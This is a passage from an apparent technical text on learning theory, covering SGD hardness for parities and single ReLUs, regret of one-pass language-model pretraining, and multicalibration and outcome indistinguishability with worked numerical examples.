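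Width can replace some of this precision. According to *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026), one well-chosen neuron can identify any parity of k bits out of D from a single gradient, if the errors in that gradient are smaller than about D^(−(k−1)/2). A specially built network can do so with errors of constant size, but needs about D^(k−1) units. For three bits out of 50, this network has 3,675 units.

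### Staircases and reused batches

Most targets are not pure parities, and the simple parts of a target can help a network learn the complicated ones. Suppose the target is z₁ + z₁z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are two of many inputs, each ±1. Early in training, the product z₁z₂ gives no signal about z₂, but the term z₁ gives a signal about z₁. Once the network responds to z₁, it can treat examples with z₁ = 1 separately. Among those, the target is 1 + z₂, which gives a signal about z₂.

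*The merged-staircase property* (2022) studied targets that a network can climb in this way, one new input at a time. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, generalised the idea. A target's leap is the largest number of new inputs that the network has to pick up at once. They conjectured that the time SGD takes on d inputs grows like d to the power of the leap, or like d² if the leap is 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with 100 inputs this gives:

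| Target | Leap | Conjectured time |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ | 1 | 10,000 |
| z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 2 | 10,000 |
| z₁ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 3 | 1,000,000 |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 | 100,000,000 |

They proved a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks and some functions of Gaussian inputs, but their proof makes technical changes to SGD. In the experiments of *The merged-staircase property*, SGD needed about d² examples to learn the target in the second row and d^2.7 to learn the one in the third.

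For Gaussian inputs, the corresponding measure is the information exponent. If the target depends only on z, the input's component along one unknown direction, its information exponent is the lowest degree of a polynomial in z that correlates with it. For example, z³ − 3z is uncorrelated with z, because z⁴ and 3z² both average 3. It is also uncorrelated with z², so its exponent is 3. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) explains that when the exponent k is above 2, SGD that uses each example once needs about d^(k−1) examples, where d is the input dimension. With 1,000 dimensions and an exponent of 3, that is about a million.

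Reusing examples can reduce the number needed. A gradient step on an example adds a multiple of the label times the input to a neuron's weights. If the neuron sees the same example again, its response already depends on the label, so the new gradient contains the label squared and higher powers. The square of z³ − 3z correlates with z², so its exponent is 2 and SGD can find the direction with far fewer examples. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) found that using each batch twice is enough to overcome the limits set by both the information exponent and the leap for many targets, though symmetric functions remain hard to learn. The learning rate also has to be large enough for the first step to matter, which may be why *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) treats both the learning rate and data reuse as deciding which exponent governs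 SGD.

This mechanism can't help with parity, because the square of a ±1 label is always 1. But Barak and colleagues found that networks trained with weight decay and repeated passes over the training set could learn sparse parities from far fewer than nᵏ examples. The networks memorised the training set first and generalised much later.

### The best single neuron

In the cases so far, some network in the class computes the target exactly. When none does, finding the best predictor in the class can be hard, even if the class contains only single neurons. In this setting, which computer scientists call agnostic learning, the labels may be anything, and the learner has to do nearly as well as the best member of the class. OPT denotes that member's expected squared error.

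As we saw with linear regression, gradient descent can find the best linear neuron, w · x. The problem is different for a ReLU neuron, which outputs max(0, w · x). Goel, Karmalkar and Klivans (2019) proved in *Time/Accuracy Tradeoffs for Learning a ReLU with respect to Gaussian Marginals* that finding a ReLU whose error is within ε of the best ReLU's is as hard as learning sparse parities from noisy labels, even with Gaussian inputs. Gaussian elimination doesn't work on noisy labels, and the best known algorithms take time that grows like n raised to a power proportional to k, where n is the number of inputs and k is the number of inputs the parity depends on.

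The proof uses a learner of ReLUs to learn parities. We multiply each ±1 input by a random positive number so that it becomes Gaussian. No ReLU predicts a parity well, but one that sums the relevant inputs does slightly better than chance. We then delete one input and run the learner on the rest. The learner still finds this slight advantage if the deleted input was irrelevant, but not if it was relevant, because the labels then look random. Repeating this for each input identifies the relevant ones. The advantage shrinks exponentially with k, so the learner has to be very accurate to detect it.

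Treating gradient descent as a statistical-query algorithm, Goel and colleagues also concluded that it can't reach the best ReLU in polynomial time. This result doesn't assume that noisy parities are hard. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression* (2023) strengthened the general result under a cryptographic assumption, showing that the exponent of the required running time grows like a power of 1/ε instead of log(1/ε).

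Bayesian methods face the same difficulty. The PAC-Bayes argument showed that a draw from a suitable Gibbs posterior is nearly as good as the best predictor in its class, given a number of examples that is manageable for one neuron. If we could always sample that posterior efficiently, we could find a nearly best ReLU efficiently, which these results rule out under their assumptions. So for some data, no efficient procedure, including SGD, can achieve the ideal Bayesian guarantee.

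Gradient descent does have weaker guarantees. Frei, Cao and Gu (2020), in *Agnostic Learning of a Single Neuron with Gradient Descent*, trained one neuron from zero weights on the squared error, with bounded inputs and labels. The result depends on the activation function and on how the model is wrong:

- If the activation is strictly increasing, the error is at most a constant times OPT, plus a term that shrinks with more data. The constant is 12(L/γ)³ + 2, where L and γ are the activation's largest and smallest slopes over the relevant range. It is therefore at least 14, and 98 if the slope varies by a factor of two.
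- For a ReLU, the error is at most a constant times √OPT, if the inputs are spread out enough. If OPT is 0.01, √OPT is 0.1.
- If some neuron gives the correct average label for every input, so that only zero-mean noise separates it from the data, gradient descent reaches OPT + ε, for a ReLU as well under the same condition on the inputs.

Random noise adds almost nothing to gradient descent's error, but gradient descent can amplify a systematic error in the model. Frei and colleagues were unsure whether the square root in their error bound for ReLUs comes from a limitation of gradient descent or of their proof.

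Other algorithms do better. Goel and colleagues reached an error of a constant times OPT^(2/3). *Robustly Learning a Single Neuron via Sharpness* (Wang, Zarifis and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that reaches a constant times OPT for many activations, including ReLUs. *Robustly Learning Monotone Single-Index Models* (Wang, Zarifis and colleagues, 2025) extends this, for Gaussian inputs, to any non-decreasing activation with a bounded slope, even if the learner doesn't know which one it is. Because the gradient of the squared error can point in the wrong direction for some of these activations, the 2025 method estimates a better direction from the data instead of following a gradient.

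Guarantees depend heavily on assumptions about the inputs. *SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Single Neurons with Massart Noise* (2022) reports that with arbitrary inputs and labels, no efficient algorithm can guarantee error within even a constant factor of the best ReLU's. *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs* (2026) goes beyond one neuron, but still assumes Gaussian inputs. Its algorithm learns sums of ReLUs with non-negative weights, with error within a polynomial factor of the best. We have no comparable guarantee for large networks trained by SGD on real data.

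### Networks built to imitate any learner

These limits do not apply to every network trained by SGD. Abbe and Sandon also proved that SGD can learn anything that some efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parities. They build a network of polynomial size whose starting weights make it behave like a computer. Each step uses a single example, and the update stores information from it in the weights while carrying out part of the other algorithm's computation. The starting weights don't depend on the target, and the method still works with small amounts of noise.

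A step of SGD on one example depends on that example's details, which averaging over a batch would mix together. Abbe and Sandon's limit on accuracy loosens as batches shrink and gives no bound for a batch of one. Statistical-query bounds therefore can't prove that ordinary SGD fails, a gap that the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also stresses. They apply most directly to noisy gradient descent on the expected loss.

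The reply leaves open whether SGD can do this with the networks and random starting weights that people use. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, proved that it sometimes can't. They studied SGD on single examples, with no added noise, and two-layer networks with ordinary random starting weights. Other methods can efficiently learn their target, a rapidly oscillating sine wave along an unknown direction. But unless the weights already point close to that direction, the expected gradient is exponentially small, so the random differences between examples dominate and the weights move almost like a random walk. In high dimensions, a random walk stays nearly perpendicular to any particular direction, so the loss barely changes for at least e^(d^(1/3)) steps, where d is the number of dimensions. If d is 8,000, that is about 485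 million steps. The result holds even if the network's units are sine waves.

The theorem requires a learning rate of at most 1/d and a loss that rewards correlation between output and target, instead of the usual squared error or log-loss. Barzilai and Shamir also proved that plain SGD with this loss needs about d^(k−1) examples to learn a target with information exponent k above 2. Earlier proofs of this covered only modified versions of SGD.

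Nearly all these results use unstructured inputs, such as random bits or Gaussian noise. In *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026), the label was the parity of three hidden variables, and the inputs came in clusters that reflected them. A two-layer network trained by ordinary SGD learned this parity from a number of examples that barely changed as the number of inputs grew. Photographs and text are also highly structured, so a target that is hard to learn on random bits may be easy on real data. Barak and colleagues left open how often practical tasks, such as language processing or writing programs, contain parity-like searches. We can't learn this from proofs about random inputs, and a network's failure on a real task may have other causes.

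## One-pass language model pretraining as online learning

A language model's training loss might show how close the model comes to the best predictor in its class. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a model predicts every token of a huge collection of text, and it traditionally goes through most of that text only once. SGD computes the loss on each batch before using that batch to change the weights. Apart from duplicated passages, the training loss therefore measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't yet trained on. A learner that predicts each item before learning from it is called an online learner, and the natural measure of its success is regret.

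### Training loss as a code length

Suppose a model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4. A good code based on these forecasts uses 1, 3 and 2 bits for them, which is the model's log-loss in base 2. Rounding to a whole number of bits adds at most about one bit over the entire text, so a lower log-loss means a shorter message. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) revived this old connection. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) uses it to compress new text with already trained models, which works only if the receiver also has the model.

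The prequential code removes this requirement. The sender and receiver agree on the random starting weights and the training procedure. The sender encodes a batch with the current network, and the receiver decodes it. Both then take the same training step, so they have the same network for the next batch. At the end, the receiver has the text and the trained network, though the sender never transmitted any weights. The message length is the summed training loss.

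Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, used the prequential code to compress image labels. With uniform guessing, the 60,000 MNIST labels take 199 kilobits and the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels take 166. The best prequential codes took 4.1 and 45.3 kilobits. Codes based on an approximate Bayesian posterior took 22.2 and 89.0, even though their training minimised the code length directly. The approximation may explain these longer codes, since nobody could compute the exact posterior's code. Blier and Ollivier retrained their networks several times on all the labels sent so far, so their result shows that networks compress well when they can reuse data, whereas one pass of SGD uses each example only once.

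*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi et al., 2026) points out that the expected prequential code length is the entropy of the data plus the summed KL divergence between the true distribution and the model at each step. We can split the KL term into the error of the best predictor in the class, which recurs on every token, and the regret against that predictor. Better training can reduce only the regret, but the loss curve combines all three terms.

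### Regret of gradient descent

For convex losses, gradient descent has low regret on any sequence of data. A loss is convex if its graph never dips below any of its tangents, as with linear regression. Write w for the weights before a step, g for the gradient there, η for the learning rate and u for any fixed weights. One step changes the squared distance to u as follows:

|new w − u|² = |w − u|² − 2η g·(w − u) + η²|g|²

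Convexity guarantees that the loss at w exceeds the loss at u by at most g·(w − u). So whenever the learner does worse than u, its step pulls it towards u, apart from the small last term. The distance can't fall below zero, which limits how often this can happen. Adding up T steps gives

regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2

where D is the starting distance to u and G is the largest length of a gradient. The best learning rate is D/(G√T), which makes the bound DG√T. With D = 10, G = 1 and a million steps, the total regret is at most 10,000, or 0.01 per step. *Neural Taylor Approximations* (2016) reports that no method can improve on this 1/√T rate for convex losses in general. The argument never asks where the data came from, so u can be the best predictor in a misspecified class.

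People mostly use language models with frozen weights, so they need a guarantee for a fixed network rather than for the total loss during training. Online-to-batch conversion provides one if the examples are independent draws from one source. The weights at each step depend only on earlier examples, so their loss on the next example is an unbiased estimate of their loss on new data. The expected loss of the weights, averaged over the run, is therefore at most the loss of u plus regret/T. *Provable Guarantees for Gradient-Based Meta-Learning* (2019) gives a short proof that, for convex losses, averaging the weights from all steps produces a predictor that also meets this bound.

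The conversion also works for neural networks if we choose one of the run's checkpoints at random instead of averaging their weights. But we lack the regret bound, because the distance argument fails when a loss isn't convex. A step that lowers the loss may then take the weights further from u.

### Regret over steps

Cutkosky, Mehta and Orabona (2023), in *Optimal Stochastic Non-smooth Non-convex Optimization through Online-to-Non-convex Conversion*, rescue part of the argument by letting an online learner choose the steps instead of the weights. The learner pays g·Δ for a step Δ, which is the change in the loss that the gradient predicts. This cost is linear in Δ, and therefore convex, however irregular the network's loss is. If we compute the gradient at a random point between the old and new weights, the prediction is right on average, so in expectation

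final loss = starting loss + regret of the steps + sum of g·u

where u is now a comparison step. Suppose each u is a short step directly against the average gradient over a stretch of training. If the gradients were consistently large, the last term would be very negative, and with low regret the loss would fall below its minimum. Since this is impossible, some stretch must have a small average gradient.

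This gives a near-stationary point, meaning that gradients taken at points within a distance δ of it average to a vector of length at most ε. Finding one takes on the order of 1/(ε³δ) gradients, so halving ε with δ fixed takes eight times as many. Cutkosky and colleagues prove that this rate is optimal when ε is not too large compared with δ. But a near-stationary point can be a very bad predictor. For example, a network that always outputs zero on 30-bit parities is near-stationary because its gradients are tiny, and it does no better than guessing.

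Adam fits the same framework. *Understanding Adam Optimizer via Online Learning of Updates* (Ahn, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that Adam chooses its steps by the standard online method follow-the-regularised-leader, with older gradients discounted. Discounting matters because the best step changes during training. Suppose a weight's gradient is 1 for 100 steps and then −1. A learner that follows the plain sum of past gradients needs another 100 steps to cancel the old gradients. If it multiplies the old sum by 0.9 at each step, it reverses direction after seven steps.

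Liu (2026), in *Adam Converges in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization*, used this view to prove the first finite-time rate for the original form of Adam on losses with kinks, such as those of ReLU networks. The bound shrinks like T^(−2/13), so halving it takes about 90 times as many steps. The proof also requires multiplying the learning rate by a new random number at every step, which nobody does in practice, and Liu doesn't know how to remove this requirement. Related results cover schedule-free SGD (Ahn, Magakyan and Cutkosky, 2024, *General framework for online-to-nonconvex conversion*) and weights confined to a fixed region (*Optimal Algorithms for Nonsmooth Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization with Constraints*, 2026). These theorems also concern near-stationary points, so they don't show how close the trained network comes to the best one.

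Networks have true regret bounds near the tangent-kernel limit, where they behave like linear models. *Provable Regret Bounds for Deep Online Learning and Control* (2021) compares a network with functions that the tangent kernel can express, which excludes functions that require the features to change. *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* (2023) makes an assumption about the tangent-kernel matrix of all T inputs. The usual form of this assumption is that the matrix is positive definite, which requires the gradients for the T inputs to be linearly independent, so the network needs at least T weights. A typical language model has about one weight for every 20 training tokens, so bounds that rely on this assumption don't apply to it.

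### What a falling loss curve can hide

Without a theorem, we might try to read the regret from the loss curve. Suppose the loss falls towards a floor of 1.8 nats per token, and after t billion tokens it is

loss = 1.8 + 1.6 × t^(−0.3)

The excess over the floor halves with every tenfold increase in data. Integrating this power law gives an average excess over the run of 1/0.7, or 1.43, times the final excess. Regret against the floor therefore grows like t^0.7, and the regret per token approaches zero.

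Now suppose that some other setting of the same network's weights has a loss of 1.5, but training never gets near it.

| Tokens | Final loss | Regret against the floor | Regret against the better weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 2.00 | 0.29 trillion nats | 0.59 trillion nats |
| 10 trillion | 1.90 | 1.4 trillion nats | 4.4 trillion nats |
| 100 trillion | 1.85 | 7.2 trillion nats | 37 trillion nats |

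Regret against the better weights eventually grows in proportion to the data and never falls below 0.3 nats per token. But the loss curve is the same whether or not the better weights exist, so we can't tell from a falling curve whether training reached the best predictor in the class. If one token in 100 were the parity of 60 random bits earlier in the text, a network that couldn't learn the rule would have a loss of ln 2 nats on each of those tokens. This would add 0.007 nats per token to the final loss, which we would probably mistake for the randomness of language.

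Loss floors fitted to training runs have the same limitation. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) describe the final loss of one-pass runs as a constant plus a term that shrinks with model size and another that shrinks with data. The constant is called the irreducible loss, but it is extrapolated from the results of one training recipe, so a model of the same size with better weights could have a loss below it.

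An experiment can show that training missed a better predictor in the class if we already know of better weights. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, compared an image network built from local filters with a fully connected network that can compute everything the filter network can. They trained both in a single pass over five million images. The filter network learned much faster and ended with a much lower error. The fully connected network's class therefore contained a better predictor than the one training found, even though every training image was new.

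We can also measure regret against the final weights, which we do have. This is the area between the loss curve and its final value, or 0.086 trillion nats after the first trillion tokens in the example. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that, when a network fits its training data almost perfectly, the expected value of a closely related regret limits how many bits it takes to describe the trained weights. In their experiments, this regret correlated with generalisation error on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at above 0.9. Language models don't fit their training text nearly that well, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Qiu and colleagues regard the regret against the final weights as only a heuristic estimate of the information in the weights. Their alternative is to train a copy of the network on text that the copy generates, with a stronger teacher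 choosing which samples to use. Recording these choices takes about one bit per weight for language models with the usual balance of size and data.

### The Bayesian rate

For a regular model with d parameters, a Bayesian's total excess loss over the best member grows like (d/2) ln T. Clarke and Barron proved this in 1990 for the case where the model contains the true distribution, and *Testing maximum entropy models with e-values* (2025) reports the same rate for a family that doesn't contain it. The excess loss on the T-th token then falls like d/(2T), so ten times as much data reduces it tenfold, compared with twofold for the power law above.

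The regret of one-pass SGD can grow logarithmically, as a Bayesian's does, but sometimes with a larger constant factor. Suppose the model is a Gaussian with variance 1 and unknown mean, and the data have variance 4. SGD with a learning rate of 1/t computes the running average of the data. After t observations, its expected excess loss on the next one is 2/t, which adds up to about 15 nats over 1,000 observations. The Bayesian with a flat prior forecasts with the same average but widens the variance to 1 + 1/t. This reduces the expected excess to ½ ln(1 + 1/t), which adds up to only 3.5 nats. *Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes* shows that Bayesian codes keep the factor of ½ on the logarithm when the model is wrong, at least when the data can take only finitely many values. With a fixed learning rate of 0.01, SGD's excess settles at about 0.01 nats per observation,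 so its regret grows in proportion to the data.

The formula is harder to apply to a language model. With d = 50 billion weights and T = 1 trillion tokens, (d/2) ln T is about 0.69 trillion nats, more than twice the regret against the floor in the table. The formula describes the limit where there is far more data than parameters, and it counts every weight as a separate thing to learn. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) derives a version for networks that uses the local learning coefficient, which can be much smaller than d/2.

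A power law doesn't rule out a Bayesian learner either. Suppose a text consists of questions about an endless list of yes-or-no facts, each with its own unknown probability, and the k-th most common fact comes up in proportion to k^(−1.43). After T questions, about T^0.7 different facts have come up. An ideal Bayesian has to learn each one separately, which adds a few nats of regret on average, so its total regret also grows like T^0.7 and its excess loss per question falls like T^(−0.3). Its model class contains the truth and its inference is exact, but its loss curve could look just like that of a network whose loss stays above what better weights would achieve.

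### Fresh data, repeated data and data order

Nakkiran and colleagues compared training on 50,000 images for 100 passes with one pass over five million different images. They used synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10, because the real set is too small for this comparison. For each of many architectures, they measured the probability that the network gave to wrong labels on test images. When they stopped training once the error on the 50,000 images reached 1 per cent, this probability was often within three percentage points in the two settings. A network that learns quickly from fresh data therefore usually generalises well from limited data. The gap grew with fewer images or without data augmentation. Log-loss differed sharply between the two settings because repeated training made the networks overconfident.

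Batch noise affects one-pass training differently from training that reuses data. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, trained image networks and a small GPT-2 language model with different batch sizes. When they reused data, small batches often led to a lower final loss, but in a single pass, larger batches were always at least as good after the same number of steps. When they switched a run from small batches to large ones, its loss dropped quickly and then followed the same curve, with a delay, as a run that had used large batches from the start. The noise seems to slow one-pass training without changing the path it follows. This is evidence against explaining pretraining as posterior sampling by batch noise, but it doesn't show that the shared path leads to the best predictor in the class.

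Training on the same data twice is a sharper test of Bayesian learning. A Bayesian's posterior already contains everything the model can learn from the data, so a second pass adds nothing. Counting the data twice would give a cold posterior, which helps only if the prior or the likelihood was poor. Chai and Xiong trained language models with 23 to 361 million weights and found that a token in the second pass lowered the loss as much as 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens would have. One pass of SGD had therefore left much unlearned in the text it had processed.

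Repeating the data eventually stops helping. With a billion distinct tokens, the loss was lowest after about 15 passes for a model with 127 million weights and after about four for one with 2 billion. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) found that, in a model with 300 million weights, repetition was more effective for larger datasets. Weight decay reduces the harm from repetition, and Chai and Xiong didn't use it. Their models are also far smaller than the leading ones, so the exact numbers may not carry over.

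The order of the data should also make no difference to a Bayesian whose hypotheses treat documents as independent, because multiplying the same probabilities in a different order gives the same posterior. For SGD, order can matter a lot. When Chai and Xiong repeated each block of text several times in a row instead of spacing out the repetitions, the loss on new text rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Shuffling the blocks within each pass changed the loss by less than 0.01. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) found that models trained on text arranged by difficulty did better than models trained on the same text after shuffling.

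Even training on the same text in different random orders produces different networks. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained models of 300 million weights on 200 million tokens, five times with different starting weights and five times with different data orders. The final loss varied little in either case, with standard deviations of 0.0076 and 0.0072. Averaging the predictions of networks that differed only in data order gave most of the benefit of an ensemble, and slightly more than averaging those of networks that differed in starting weights. Since averaging identical predictors gains nothing, the networks must have learned different functions from the same text.

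### After pretraining

The weights people use have usually gone through further training, which isn't one-pass and doesn't always involve predicting text. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on a small set of example answers, often several times. One experiment in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) repeats 200 examples many times. After the first pass, the training loss no longer measures forecasts of new text, so the sum of the losses isn't a prequential code length.

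Reinforcement learning changes the objective as well. The model writes a response and receives a reward for it. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) treats this as a contextual bandit, a problem in which the learner sees the reward only for the action it took. There is no next token to compare with a forecast, and the text depends on the model's own choices. We can define regret for rewards too, but low log-loss regret in pretraining does not bound it.

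## Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability

If a coin is fair but the class contains only two models, which give heads a probability of 0.3 and 0.6, the Bayesian and the best-in-class learner both end at 0.6. We can detect the error by counting heads, since about 60 per cent of tosses simulated from this model land heads, compared with about half of real tosses. Tests like this give us another standard, which requires neither a true model nor Bayesian updating. We choose a family of tests, and a predictor passes if no test in the family can distinguish its simulated outcomes from real ones.

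### Calibration and multicalibration

A predictor is calibrated if 30 per cent of the cases to which it gives probability 0.3 turn out positive, and likewise for every other probability it gives. This is a weak requirement. If half of a population has a 50 per cent risk of some illness and the other half has a 10 per cent risk, predicting 0.3 for everybody is calibrated but wrong for both halves.

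*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection. The groups can overlap and can be any sets that a simple program can pick out from the data. The aim was fairness, since a lender's model could be calibrated for a poor community by giving everyone in it the community's average probability of repaying a loan, which would hurt the members who are likely to repay.

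Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, write the condition as a limit γ that holds for every test c in the family:

|average of c(x, f(x)) × (y − f(x))| ≤ γ

Here x is a case, f(x) is the predicted probability, y is the outcome (1 or 0), and the test c returns a number between −1 and 1. Suppose 10 per cent of people belong to some group and have a prediction of 0.3, but half of them fall ill. A test that returns 1 for these people and 0 for everyone else gives an average of 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.02. We can call this the test's gap.

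### Levels of outcome indistinguishability

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, describe the same idea as an audit. A medical board examines a program that predicts whether patients will survive for five years. The board receives a patient's file together with either the real outcome or a simulated one, drawn with the program's predicted probability. The program is outcome indistinguishable if, for every test in the family,

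|P(test returns 1 on a real outcome) − P(test returns 1 on a simulated outcome)| ≤ ε

The standard has four levels, which differ in what else the board can see:

| Level | Access to the program |
|---|---|
| No access | None |
| Sample access | Its prediction for the patient in the file |
| Oracle access | Its predictions for any patients the board asks about |
| Code access | The code itself |

Dwork and colleagues proved that the sample-access level is equivalent to multicalibration, for closely related families of tests and groups. For example, one test returns 1 if the patient belongs to the group above, has a prediction of 0.3 and has a positive outcome. It returns 1 for 5 per cent of real outcomes and 3 per cent of simulated ones, the same gap of 0.02. The no-access level is equivalent to multiaccuracy, a weaker condition that requires predictions to be right on average in each group,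 but not at each predicted value.

If the tests are circuits of size s, some predictor of size about s/ε² passes all of them at the sample-access level, however complicated the real process is. At the oracle-access level, where each test makes q queries, the construction gives a predictor of size about s × q^(1/ε²). With ε = 0.1 and two queries, ignoring constants, the sizes are 100 × s and 2¹⁰⁰ × s. Under plausible assumptions, no construction for the upper two levels gives predictors of size polynomial in both s and 1/ε.

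### Correcting the predictor

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm turns any predictor into a multicalibrated one:

1. Search for a group and a predicted value where the average outcome differs from the prediction by more than a set tolerance.
2. Move those predictions to the average outcome.
3. Repeat until the search finds nothing.

The algorithm eventually stops because every correction lowers the squared error over the whole population, even if it spoils the calibration of an overlapping group. If the algorithm predicts 0.3 for 10 per cent of people and the true rate among them is 0.5, changing the prediction to 0.5 lowers the squared error by 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.3)² = 0.004. Predicting 0.5 for everyone gives a squared error of 0.25, and the error can't fall below zero, so an algorithm that starts there can make at most 62 corrections of this size. If outcomes are random enough that even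 the true probabilities have a squared error of 0.2, the limit is 12.

This also shows that multicalibration doesn't conflict with accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that, for any chosen set of predictors, some multicalibrated predictor has nearly as low a squared error as the best of them and is only slightly more complex. The search in step 1 takes the most computation. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of groups, and in general it is as hard as a weak form of agnostic learning, the problem that made the best ReLU hard to find.

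### One predictor for many losses

The best-in-class guarantees in earlier sections concern one loss at a time, but people use the same prediction for different decisions. If missing an illness is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor should treat everyone whose risk is above 0.1. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) calls a predictor an omnipredictor for a class of hypotheses and a family of losses if, for each loss, applying a simple rule like these thresholds to its predictions does almost as well as the best hypothesis in the class for that loss.

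They proved that a multicalibrated predictor is an omnipredictor for all convex losses that don't change too steeply. Each hypothesis in the class recommends an action for each case. Among cases with the same prediction v, multicalibration makes the recommended action uncorrelated with the outcome, so the average action is the same for positive and negative cases. With a convex loss, replacing varying actions by their average never raises the expected loss, so some single action does at least as well as the hypothesis. Because a fraction v of these cases are positive, we can work out the best single action from v and the loss alone.

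The class doesn't have to contain the truth, and the omnipredictor usually lies outside it. In one of Gopalan and colleagues' examples, the probability of a positive label is x₁/(x₁ + x₂), and the best linear classifier changes direction with the relative weight given to false positives and false negatives. A single omnipredictor does nearly as well as the best linear classifier for every weighting.

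The theorem doesn't extend to non-convex losses. However, *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) reports a later result that calibration plus multiaccuracy is enough even for these. The later argument uses different tests, which, as *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) explains, must be built from the losses. For each hypothesis, a test returns the difference between the hypothesis's loss if the outcome is 1 and its loss if the outcome is 0.

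The true probabilities pass every test, but a predictor that is far from them can pass too. Dwork and colleagues give an example in which half of all individuals are certain to have a positive outcome and half are certain to have a negative one, but no efficient procedure can tell them apart. Predicting 1/2 for everyone then passes every efficient test, although every prediction is off by 1/2. The test that returns 1 where the true probability is above the prediction and −1 where it is below has a gap equal to the average distance between the two. Passing the tests guarantees that a predictor is close to the true probabilities only if the family includes this test or a good approximation to it.

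### Does minimising the loss achieve this?

Minimising the loss over a class doesn't even guarantee calibration. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, give an example with logistic regression. Half of the examples are negative, with inputs spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half are positive, with inputs spread evenly from −1 to 3. So half of the examples between −1 and 1 are positive, and all of those above 1 are. The logistic curve with the lowest log-loss has a slope of about 1.45. It gives probability 0.75 to inputs near 0.76, where the true rate is 0.5, and 0.85 to inputs near 1.2, where the true rate is 1.

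We could lower the loss by changing every prediction between 0.19 and 0.81 to 0.5 and moving the others to 0 or 1, but no logistic curve has this shape. The paper proves that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its predictions lowers its expected log-loss. In an approximate version of this result, if no smooth relabelling lowers the squared error by more than 0.0001, a smoothed measure of calibration error is at most 0.01. A neural network can compute such a relabelling with a few extra layers, so a network trained until its loss is hard to lower further should be nearly calibrated.

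The multicalibration theorem extends this argument to tests that also look at the input. Suppose a network f has n units, and a test c that a network of k units can compute finds a gap β. Add β × c to the prediction, and clip the result to lie between 0 and 1. The squared error changes by at most

−2β × (average of c × (y − f)) + β² × (average of c²) ≤ −2β² + β² = −β²

The corrected predictor is a network with n + k + 2 units. So if f's squared error is at most 0.0004 above the lowest that a network of that size can achieve, no test of k units will show a gap above 0.02.

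The lowest squared error for networks of size n never rises as n grows, and it always lies between 0 and 1. Adding k + 2 units can therefore lower it by more than α for at most (k + 2)/α values of n. With k = 100 and α = 0.0004, that is 255,000 sizes, or about a quarter of one per cent of all sizes up to 100 million. At every other size, the best network passes all the 100-unit tests to within 0.02, even if no network of that size matches the true function.

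The assumption is about how well training did. If a network's squared error exceeds the best for its size by δ, the limit on the gap rises to √(α + δ). A δ of 0.01 raises the limit from 0.02 to 0.10, and δ can be much larger. For example, a network that outputs 1/2 on 30-bit parities has a squared error of 0.25, while a network with 45 hidden units could reach zero. With the parity itself as the test, the gap is 0.5.

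Błasiok and colleagues say that their multicalibration theorem doesn't cover SGD, and that it would be wrong to conclude that a low loss automatically brings fairness. They suggest that the theorem may apply to one-pass training, where SGD works directly on the expected loss, if training gets close to the minimum. Chai and Xiong's language models were not close to the minimum after one pass, since a second pass improved them about as much as fresh text did.

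We can test this assumption on a finished network, unlike a claim about posteriors. We train a small second network on held-out data to predict the first one's errors. If it finds a gap of β, the first network was not multicalibrated, and we know how to lower its squared error by at least β². Finding no gap is weaker evidence that the first network is multicalibrated, because a second network trained by SGD would miss the parity too.

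### Audits of trained models

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran correction algorithms more than 45,000 times on tabular, image and text data, with 10 to 20 overlapping groups for each dataset (*When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*). The table gives the calibration error in the worst group. Isotonic regression is a standard method that ignores groups and fits an increasing curve from predictions to observed rates.

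| Network and data | As trained | After the better multicalibration algorithm | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, medical survey | 0.086 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| DistilBERT, online comments | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ResNet-56, product reviews | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.078 |

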